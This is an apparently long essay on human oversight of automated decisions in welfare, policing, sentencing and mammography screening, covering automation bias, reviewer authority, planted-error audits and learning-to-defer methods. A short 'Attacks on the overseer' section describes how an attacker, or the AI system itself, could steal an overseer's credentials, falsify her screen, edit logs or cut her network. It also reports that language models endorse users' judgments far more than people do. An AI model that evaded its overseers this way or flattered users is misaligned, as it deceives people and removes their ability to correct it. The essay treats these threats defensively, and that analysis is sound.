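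For the same reason, an explanation from the machine can't replace independent information. It describes how the machine used the data it had. Researchers have at least tested explanations, with conflicting results. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with advice from a machine. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong and came with a limited but easy-to-read explanation. The European Union paper also cites a 2023 study that supports well-designed explanations as a way to reduce over-reliance, and a 2021 study in which explanations increased it. The results may conflict because some explanations let a reader check the answer, while others only make it sound reasonable.

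The people in the grading workshops also designed their own screens on paper. All four groups included ways to sort or filter the answers, and two left out the button for accepting each grade to avoid grading everything again. Leaving it out makes sense for spot checks, but it would be dangerous for payment cut-offs, where a decision must not count as approved unless someone has clicked. One group drew the AI as a penguin that danced when a student had answered well. Faas and colleagues caution that such features can make the job more enjoyable but may also make people trust the machine too much.

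They derived twelve design considerations from these sketches and a theory of what makes work satisfying, such as giving overseers varied work, a clearly defined role and feedback on the effects of their changes. They have not tested whether these considerations help overseers catch more errors.

### When nobody answers

Reviewers fall ill or get busy with other cases, so a designer has to decide what happens when no one answers. The system can pass a case to a named deputy after a fixed time, but it still needs a default in case the deputy doesn't answer either. For a payment cut-off, the sensible default is to keep paying, because an agency can usually bear a few weeks of overpayment more easily than a family can go a few weeks without money.

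Stopping an automated system can be dangerous. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash, and an insulin pump that switches off can endanger its user. A safe stop in these cases means moving to a simpler state that the system can maintain without help. The car pulls over onto the hard shoulder, and the pump returns to a preset dose. A program halfway through transferring a batch of records should finish or undo the transfer before it pauses, so that no records go missing.

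When an automated system stops, people may also have to take over in a crisis they aren't ready for. In 2009 ice interfered with the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had too little training in flying manually in such conditions and didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died. Anyone planning a stop has to consider how much warning the people taking over will get and how recently they have practised.

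Office systems need a similar plan. When HMRC halted its new enquiries, it would have done better to also restart the suspended payments while staff checked those cases.

### Authority, time and protection from penalty

Overseers need permission to use these controls, and they need to know that using them won't count against them. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially override the result. But according to the European Union paper, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

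Targets can keep staff from correcting automated decisions even when no rule forbids it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

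The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and making sure they don't fear consequences for overriding the machine. The evidence for this comes mostly from failures like those in Poland and Australia, not from trials that added these protections and measured the result. Letting trainees experience the system's failures has more direct support, since research has found that it can reduce automation bias.

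If an agency rewards its reviewers for a low rate of overrides, they will approve too many of the system's decisions, and if it rewards a high rate, they will reject good ones. It would be fairer to judge reviewers by whether each of their decisions was reasonable given what they could see at the time.

But authority and protection don't guarantee that overseers will use their power to help the people affected. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that wants its reviewers to prevent discrimination therefore has to make that an explicit part of their job.

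A specific person also needs to be responsible for oversight. Gaube and colleagues wrote a template for planning oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They tested whether the template is practical but not whether organisations that use it make fewer errors.

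### Keeping records and making decisions reversible

Each override should leave a record of what the machine recommended, what the reviewer saw, what she decided and why. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. Keeping these stages separate helps locate a fault. A reviewer who rejects a good recommendation may need more training, but training won't help if she decides correctly and the payment system then pays the wrong person.

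When reviewers write down why they override decisions, managers can use those reasons to improve the system. Suppose reviewers override 60 cut-offs in a month and note each time that the claimant had returned by land from Ireland. A manager who reads the notes can see that the travel data have a gap and get it fixed. With only the totals, the manager would see a slight rise in overrides and may conclude that the reviewers have become too lenient.

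Overrides can't reveal errors that every reviewer missed, so someone should also re-examine a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine. Complaints can also reveal these errors, but they come only from people who know they can complain and have the time to do it.

Designers can also make decisions easier to reverse. Software can hide a deleted file for 30 days before erasing it, and an agency can hold back a disputed sum without closing the whole claim. These decisions then need less checking beforehand, so reviewers can spend more time on decisions that nobody can undo. But reversibility also depends on how quickly the agency acts, as families found while they waited for HMRC to reinstate their payments.

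### Testing the arrangement with planted errors

An agency can do all of this and still not know whether its reviewers would catch a wrong decision. It can't tell from how often they agree with the machine. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have checked carefully and found the system nearly always right, or they may not have checked at all.

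Planting errors among a system's decisions can show whether the people overseeing it check them carefully or not at all. Airport security staff already use a similar technique called Threat Image Projection, in which a computer inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The European Union paper recommends the same approach for automated decisions, but it gives no figures on how many planted threats screeners catch or whether the practice helps them find real ones.

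To test its reviewers, the benefits agency could add 50 wrong cut-offs to the month's 1,500, preferably modelled on mistakes it has made, and withdraw them before they affect anyone. Checking them would take about 17 hours, which would have to come from the time set aside for the random sample. If the reviewers caught 30 of the 50, their measured rate would be 60%, but with so few tests their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If 5% of the 1,500 real cut-offs were wrong, reviewers working at the 60% rate would stop about 45 of the 75 errors and miss about 30.

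The agency also needs to count false alarms. If the same reviewers block 10% of the 1,425 correct cut-offs, they will make more than 140 bad overrides to make 45 good ones. That would reduce accuracy if all mistakes counted equally. The agency might still accept this, because stopping a payment by mistake may leave a family unable to pay the rent, while continuing one by mistake costs money. It should decide which rates are acceptable before it runs the test, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever it finds.

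A high catch rate on planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and reviewers who know about them may look harder than usual. The extra attention helps claimants while the tests continue, but the catch rate may fall once they stop.

### Attacks on the overseer

Anyone who wants to misuse an automated system has a reason to target the person who can stop it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyses human oversight as if it were software and looks for its weak points. An attacker with an overseer's login could issue commands in her name. The attacker could also alter the information on her screen to mislead her into approving a harmful decision, then edit the logs to hide it. Other attacks include overloading the network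 so that she can't reach the controls, or bribing or threatening her. The AI system itself may be the attacker if it has enough access to find her credentials or change the logs.

The analysis is theoretical and includes no test on a working system, but it supports some inexpensive precautions. The machine shouldn't have access to the accounts that approve its actions or be able to edit the record of those actions, and the stop control should work even when the machine's own network is down.

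The risk of a network attack also makes it harder to choose what the system should do by default when nobody answers. If decisions go ahead, an attacker can get a harmful one through by cutting off the overseers. If everything halts, the attacker can shut down the whole service in the same way. A benefits agency that keeps paying when nobody answers protects families from such an attack, but it also gives fraudsters a reason to start one. The agency could limit how long payments continue without a review and have staff phone claimants before the limit runs out.

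## The case that human review gives false security

An agency that tests its reviewers by planting errors among the decisions they check may find that they miss most of them. Few agencies have to run such a test, and none of the oversight policies that Green surveyed requires testing how well people and an algorithm work together before the algorithm is used.

Green makes the fullest version of the sceptics' case in his work on government algorithms. He finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. The first is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The second is that requiring it anyway makes faulty systems look safe and shifts the blame for their mistakes from vendors and agency leaders to front-line staff.

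### What the rules ask of reviewers

Laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions miss many of the decisions that worry people most, because a judge or social worker formally makes them. These laws also give an agency a reason to add a reviewer who rubber-stamps the automated decisions, which regulators could detect only by looking closely at the agency's work. The right to have a person reconsider a decision helps only people who know they have it, and only after the decision has hurt them.

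Other policies rely on officials' discretion, which helps only if officials can tell when the machine is wrong. Green cites a large body of research in which people mostly couldn't. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but Green finds little evidence that their requirements would help. American judges already have the authority to disagree with an algorithm, and he thinks they often use it badly. Explaining the algorithm to reviewers can backfire, as it did with the clinicians who chose antidepressants. Telling reviewers to weigh all the relevant information may not work either, because automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output. Experiments with judges, law students and members of the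 public suggest that seeing a risk score also leads people to unknowingly give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge who sincerely treats the score as one factor among many may still pass a different sentence because of it.

Green doubts that better training or design can fully solve this. He repeats Bainbridge's objection to having people check a machine that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Agencies also want consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the reviewer, so nobody can say how often a good reviewer should disagree. European and British guidance warns that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But if a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it equally often. A reviewer who disagrees more than 5% of the time to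 prove she is paying attention must be rejecting some correct decisions.

### How a reviewer makes a faulty system acceptable

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. It worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, so it required a list of warnings to accompany them and otherwise relied on judges' discretion to guard against error and bias. To protect due process, it said that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

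Green finds this circular. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if they may not change any, judges have no reason to look at the scores. The contradiction is less stark than he suggests, because a score can change a sentence slightly without determining it. But he is right that the court had little evidence that judges could limit a score's influence in this way. The court allowed a tool it didn't fully trust because it expected judges to correct the tool's errors.

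Officials can also use the reviewer to take credit for an algorithm's successes and avoid blame for its failures. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such an inaccurate tool could still produce useful leads if officers checked every one, but a department that knew the figure should have planned for officers who didn't. Green accepts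 that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

He adds that even perfect reviewers would not remove every objection. Some critics of police facial recognition think it unjust to track people this way even when the matches are right. Good error correction would not address their objection, but it would make the technology harder to oppose.

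### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this way of assigning blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure that she had limited power to prevent.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank.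 Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Shutting off the pumps made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission said the accident would have been minor without human failures, although it also found systemic problems at the plant. But the operators had acted on misleading information in a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

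Regulators can make blaming the human operator almost automatic. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and the pilot is responsible for the aircraft. Elish argues that when the handover goes wrong, as it did on Air France Flight 447, only the pilot can be at fault because the autopilot has met its standard.

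Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish thinks a crumple zone is more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. She picked her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how common crumple zones are.

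The law article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting legal liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, because the organisations that create AI products can use contracts to limit their own liability. Green would not give front-line staff complete immunity, but he would judge them less harshly if their agency should never have used the algorithm or if nobody could reasonably have overseen it.

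### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They complain that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that person is for, and they list nine possible roles:

- **Corrective:** fix factual errors, adapt the result to unusual circumstances, or counter bias.
- **Resilience:** take over or stop the system in an emergency.
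- **Justificatory:** give reasons for the decision.
- **Dignitary:** show respect for the person whom the decision affects.
- **Accountability:** take legal or moral responsibility.
- **Stand-in:** show that someone has done something about the risks of automation.
- **Friction:** slow the process down.
- **Warm body:** keep a human in a job.
- **Interface:** help people use the system, as a tax adviser does when she enters a client's details.

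The same person often has several of these roles, which require different powers. A reviewer must be able to change a result to correct errors, but she only has to understand a decision to explain it, and only has to be present to take the blame. If a benefits agency expects one employee to do all three but gives her no way to change the outcome, she will have to defend decisions she would have rejected and answer for them when they turn out to be wrong.

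Some of a human reviewer's roles conflict even when she has every power she needs. A lawmaker may include a reviewer out of respect for defendants, even though she makes the forecasts less accurate. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may say they are needed to correct errors. They may be right, but if accuracy is the goal, a better algorithm might achieve it without them.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows that human review may prevent many errors and still leave many uncorrected. Its MiDAS system accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, often without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. A defender of human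 review can still say that reviewers probably spared many innocent people, but a sceptic can reply that an agency shouldn't use a system that is wrong almost half the time even after review. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state which roles they want humans to fill and then regulate the whole system, including its design, training and management. American railway rules already do some of this by requiring the designers of automatic train-stopping systems to allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information.

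### The people around the reviewer

A reviewer's colleagues may matter as much to oversight as the information on her screen. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop expertise by dealing with other people, not by accumulating knowledge on their own. The quality of oversight therefore depends on reviewers' relationships with one another, with developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

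An AI system can weaken these relationships. A caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about a difficult claim may not bother when the screen shows a precise-looking risk score. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted models that did this. Someone who gets used to that much agreement may become less willing to hear that she is wrong.

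Banks wants developers to study how professionals work together and to have them help choose the data and monitor the system. HMRC's temporary staff might have learned from the experienced staff in the pilot why the payroll check mattered. But Banks offers a theory and doesn't test whether closer relationships help reviewers catch more errors. Relationships can also make oversight worse. In Poland's employment offices, local managers discouraged advisers from overriding the algorithm.

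### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which would require agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want to remove reviewers and let algorithms run unsupervised.

The agency would first justify the algorithm in a written report. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes.

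| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency planned to use people and the algorithm together, it would also need evidence that people could oversee the algorithm and that the combination improved decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and carry little risk, then repeating them with the kind of staff who would do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the results, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

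It would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had reviewed and approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must report on how they would use it, and the City Council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the plan.

HMRC would have benefited from a requirement to test its process with the staff who would run it. Its pilot with experienced staff revealed little about how temporary staff would perform without the payroll records. HMRC would also have had to test the process and seek approval again when it moved the payroll check, since approval of the pilot's design would not have been enough.

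### How defenders of human review reply

Many of the worst failures involved reviewers who had little chance to review cases properly. HMRC's temporary staff lacked information, Robodebt's staff were under pressure to process cases quickly, and some Polish advisers were not allowed to disagree. These cases don't show how well reviewers would do with enough time, information and authority. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question, and cites evidence that people can make better use of an algorithm if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

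Much of the dispute is therefore about the burden of proof. Defenders of human review would keep the reviewers and improve their working conditions, while Green would not let an agency use the algorithm until the agency had shown that its reviewers could oversee it. His approach is safer if the officials now making the decisions do a decent job, but if they make more mistakes than the algorithm would, the delay will harm the people they judge.

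Another reply is that institutional approval can't catch errors in individual cases. Suppose a city council approves a system because tests show it is right 98% of the time. If it makes 50,000 decisions, about 1,000 will be wrong, and the councillors can't know which. Monitoring may reveal that the system often fails people who have recently moved house, but someone still has to check a particular claimant's file to see that she is one of them. Public approval also offers weak protection to a small or unpopular group, because a majority may accept errors that fall on other people. Green's proposal partly answers this objection by leaving decisions that require much discretion mainly to people, but it does less for a claimant whose case only looked routine.

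Removing the person may also leave nobody to appeal to. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, argues that courts and agencies owe people the chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what prison or the loss of benefits is like. It cites the principle from *Morgan v. United States* that the person who hears a case must also decide it. By that standard, an official who listens kindly but leaves the decision to a machine has not given anyone a hearing. The principle is a reason to keep a person with real power to decide, at least on appeal, but it is as strong an objection as Green's to reviewers who lack that power.

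### What evidence would decide between them

Researchers could test Green's claim about people's abilities by using cases with known answers to compare the algorithm alone, the algorithm with hurried reviewers, and the algorithm with reviewers who have time, independent information and freedom to disagree. If the well-supported reviewers caught most of the errors and overturned few correct decisions, poor oversight would seem to result from design and staffing. If they did little better than the hurried ones, the task would probably be too hard. Records from courts and agencies could show whether overrides also improve decisions outside the laboratory, and whether they help some groups while harming others.

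The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms needs different evidence. In Austria and Detroit, officials used human review to defend systems they had already adopted, but this doesn't show that they would have rejected those systems without it. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare governments that accept a human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard with governments that demand proof first, and see which algorithms each adopts and abandons.

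## The case for dividing decisions between machine and person

Green proposes deciding once, for a whole algorithm, how much of the work to leave to people. Supporters of a third view would decide this case by case. The machine decides the cases it handles better than a person would and passes the rest to a person, a practice known as deferral.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to combine people and machines, contrasts deferral with ordinary oversight, in which the machine decides and a person then checks. With deferral, only one of them handles each case. An online forum's software might remove obvious hate speech itself but leave a sarcastic post to a moderator, who judges it without seeing a recommendation and so can't follow one blindly. But nobody checks the machine's decisions on the posts it handles. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR could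 also apply to decisions the machine makes alone if they are serious enough.

### The deferral rule

Let x stand for everything the machine knows about a case. Three quantities matter:

- M(x), the machine's expected loss, meaning the average harm from its mistakes on cases like x
- H(x), the person's expected loss on the same cases
- c(x), the cost of having the person review the case

If the machine keeps the case, the expected cost is M(x). If it defers, the expected cost is H(x) + c(x). The total over all cases is the sum of these amounts, so as long as one choice doesn't affect another, the total is smallest when each case goes wherever it costs less. The machine should therefore defer when:

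M(x) > H(x) + c(x)

If all mistakes are equally serious, M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that the machine and the person are wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove a version of the rule for this case in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. When review is free, the best policy defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the machine to be right.

In practice, deferring one case affects whether others can be deferred, because reviewers have limited hours. An agency can account for this by raising c(x) until the deferred cases fit the time available. Reviewers then get the cases where they improve most on the machine's decisions per minute of review.

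*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) raises the question of how a person could do better than a machine that makes the best possible use of the information it receives. A person can do so by using facts the machine never receives. Real machines also fall short of this ideal, often because they have too little training data, which gives the person another advantage. That advantage shrinks as machines improve, but the value of her extra information doesn't shrink in the same way.

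The machine has to predict when a person's information will help, which is difficult because it doesn't have that information. For example, a travel match without payroll records could still learn that staff do well on working-age claimants, who are likely to have a payroll record.

### Where a confidence threshold goes wrong

The simplest rule is to send a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence falls below a fixed level. The idea goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. If passing on a case is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the machine decides only when its confidence is at least 80%.

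A threshold does not account for how good the person is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the paper that introduced "learning to defer", shows that a threshold is equivalent to the full rule only if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. It gives the example of software that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send these to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty.

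Suppose a benefits agency's software checks 1,000 claimants for signs that they have moved abroad. Half are employees and half are self-employed. The software is right about 85% of the employees and 70% of the self-employed, whose travel is harder to interpret, and its confidence scores accurately reflect these rates. Staff can look up the employees in the payroll system, so they get 97% of them right. For the self-employed, staff have only the travel data that the software has already used. They interpret it less consistently than the software does and get 60% right.

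| Who decides | Employees right (of 500) | Self-employed right (of 500) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 425 | 350 | 775 |
| Staff decide everything | 485 | 300 | 785 |
| 80% threshold sends staff the self-employed | 425 | 300 | 725 |
| Deferral rule sends staff the employees | 485 | 350 | 835 |

The threshold gives a worse result than having no staff. Changing it doesn't help much, because a threshold below 70% sends no claimants to staff and one above 85% sends them all. The deferral rule sends staff only the employees. If a review counts as 0.05 of a mistake, the expected loss on an employee is 0.15 for the software and 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 for staff. On a self-employed claimant, it is 0.30 for the software and 0.45 for staff.

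### Learning to defer

To apply the full rule, a system has to estimate the person's errors as well as its own. Madras and colleagues jointly trained a system to make predictions and to choose which cases to defer to the person, so that the combined system would be as accurate as possible. They couldn't get good data on real decision-makers, so they simulated decision-makers with a second model that had some extra information.

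One test on records of criminal defendants used a simulated judge that was unreliable about younger people, with 30% of its answers about them reversed. The system learned to refer more older defendants and fewer younger ones to the judge. Its best versions were more accurate than either the machine or the judge alone, even though the judge was less accurate overall than the machine.

Mozannar and Sontag found a neater way to train such a system. They treat "defer" as one more answer that the machine can give. Each training example needs the facts of the case, the right answer y, and the person's own answer. The machine spreads a total probability of 1 over all the possible answers, including "defer", and training tries to minimise:

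loss = −log p(y) − r × log p(defer)

Here r is 1 if the person got this case right and 0 if not. Training always pushes up the probability of the right answer, and if the person was right, it also pushes up the probability of deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough model, p(defer) becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right, and the probability of each answer becomes proportional to the chance that it is true. Choosing the most probable option is then equivalent to following the deferral rule when reviews are free.

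Training all parts of the system together also lets the machine specialise in what the person does badly. For example, a simple model might be unable to learn to judge two groups well at once. If the person already judges the larger group perfectly, the model should concentrate on the smaller one, even though it would then perform worse if tested alone.

Two separately trained models can also be used to estimate the machine's and the person's reliability, and the estimates compared. Mozannar and Sontag's joint method beat this approach by about 6 percentage points in simulations with very simple models. On a standard set of images the gain was only about 1 point, but with the training data cut to 2,000 images it was much larger (70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training). On a set of offensive tweets there was little difference. Joint training therefore seems to help most when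 the model is simple or data are scarce.

Their test closest to using real people drew on images that had each been labelled by about 50 online workers. They simulated an average worker by drawing from these labels. The worker alone was right 95.2% of the time. The joint system was right 96.3% of the time while deciding about half of the images itself. The version with separate estimates reached 95.1%, no better than leaving every image to the worker.

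An agency that wanted to copy this would need records of its staff's decisions on cases where it later learned the right answer. It might also have to start again when those staff left.

### Choosing among several people

With several reviewers, the rule compares the machine's expected loss with each person's expected loss plus the cost of that person's time, and sends the case to whichever has the lowest total. Keswani, Celis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation*, give the example of content moderators. A moderator who doesn't know a post's dialect may misread it, so the system should try to send the post to one who does. It could also send the post to a small committee, although combining the members' answers raises further questions.

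The best reviewer can't take every case, so the value placed on her time has to rise as her queue grows. Otherwise a case that a colleague could decide almost as well today may wait a month for her.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers extended the early methods from one expert to several. Recent work addresses practical obstacles. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers using several experts on a limited budget, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) covers working from only a few examples of people's decisions, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary while the system is in use.

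### Trials in breast cancer screening

The best experiments on deferral with real people come from breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The great majority of women screened don't have cancer, so a machine might take over a lot of the routine work.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI gave each scan a risk score and sent it to one or two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according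 to interim results described by ecancer.

MASAI's results are impressive, but the trial tested a cautious kind of deferral in which at least one radiologist still read every scan. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from sending each scan to the right number of readers.

A larger German study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan to be clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) estimates that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while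 calling back about the same number of women for more tests.

PRAIM wasn't randomised, and Vara, which makes the software, helped run and write up the study. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for scans tagged normal, then switched to another program for the harder ones. The researchers had to adjust their analysis for this.

Radiologists in PRAIM could still read the scans tagged normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag or an alert. *Collaborating with AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on teamwork, cites similar findings that people put in less effort when a machine is confident. Among the scans tagged normal, radiologists using the software found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, while those working without it found 2.3. The two sets of women weren't strictly comparable and the cancers were few (20 and 25), so the difference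 may not mean much, but it could also mean that the tag made some radiologists less careful.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been about 17% higher than with standard reading, and recalls 15% lower. A trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested a similar approach on 31,301 women. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). It passed scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every scan also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women.

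The partly automated method cut radiologists' work by 64%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it found 15% more cancers but also called back nearly 15% more women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* adds that the method found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 24 that standard reading found. In 11 of those 24, the software had scored the scan as low risk, so no radiologist would have looked at it.

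The software passed roughly 21,000 scans. Having two radiologists read them all would take about 42,000 readings, or nearly 4,000 for each of those 11 extra cancers. At 39 seconds per reading, the average time the German radiologists spent on scans tagged normal, that is around 40 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with those hours. A country with a severe shortage of radiologists might find more cancers by screening more women.

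All three studies used thresholds on the machine's score, and none tried to predict which scans radiologists would misread. The strongest evidence from real workplaces therefore supports the simplest method, but it comes from a field where the people are highly trained and the machine can recognise many easy cases. Learning to defer may do better where people's skills vary more, but the evidence for it comes mainly from simulated people.

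The operator also has to choose the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, points out that the amount of work saved depends on this choice and is not a fixed property of the software. It reports that recall rates fell in a Danish programme and rose in a Spanish one, apparently because the two programmes set different thresholds and settled disagreements differently.

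Deferral may also change how well people judge the cases left to them. In Córdoba, the scans left for radiologists contained more than 20 cancers per 1,000, about three times the rate in a normal screening list. An estimate of H(x) made when radiologists read every scan might be wrong once they see only difficult cases.

### Using deferral to make decisions fairer

A machine is often less accurate for one group than for another, perhaps because it had fewer examples of that group to learn from. Passing on more of that group's cases could close the gap. Madras and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

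total loss = error + α × gap between groups

The gap measures how much the groups differ in their false positive and false negative rates, and α sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to reduce it. The penalty applies to all final decisions, including the person's, so the system must also account for the person's bias. When Madras and colleagues simulated a heavily biased decision-maker, the system learned to counteract the bias by deferring at different rates for the two groups.

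Dividing decisions between software and staff works only if the designer knows how biased the staff are. Suppose software wrongly cuts off 12% of eligible migrants and 5% of other eligible claimants, so the agency sends all the migrants' cases to staff. If staff wrongly cut off 8% of eligible migrants, the gap shrinks from 7 points to 3. If they wrongly cut off 15%, it grows to 10. Migrants then bear nearly all the effects of the staff's prejudice, because staff hardly see anyone else. Migrants may also wait weeks for a decision that other people get at once.

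Adding even an unbiased person to an automated system can make its decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for their software alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When they combined the two, using separate estimates of each one's reliability, the gap was 0.449, about twice that of the software alone.

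Human review can widen the gap between two groups when the machine makes high-confidence errors about one and low-confidence errors about the other. Suppose it wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless posts in one dialect with high confidence, and 10 of 100 in another with low confidence. If only low-confidence flags go to a moderator, the moderator sees just the 10 and clears nearly all of them. The gap in wrongful flags grows from 20 percentage points to nearly 30, even though the moderator has treated everyone fairly.

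Surprisingly, Mozannar and Sontag got a smaller gap, 0.151, with a simulated moderator who made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English. Testing each part of a combined system doesn't show whether the whole is fair, so designers have to measure the final decisions for each group.

### How people's decisions train the machine

Deferral can also improve the machine, because every case that a person decides is a possible training example.

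**Active learning.** When it is expensive to find the right answer, an agency can investigate the cases from which the machine will learn most. Say it has 10,000 unchecked claims and can afford to investigate 200. It could choose those for which the software's estimate is closest to 50%. Information theory gives a simple measure of how much the answer to a yes-or-no question tells us on average, where p is the estimated probability of "yes":

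−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

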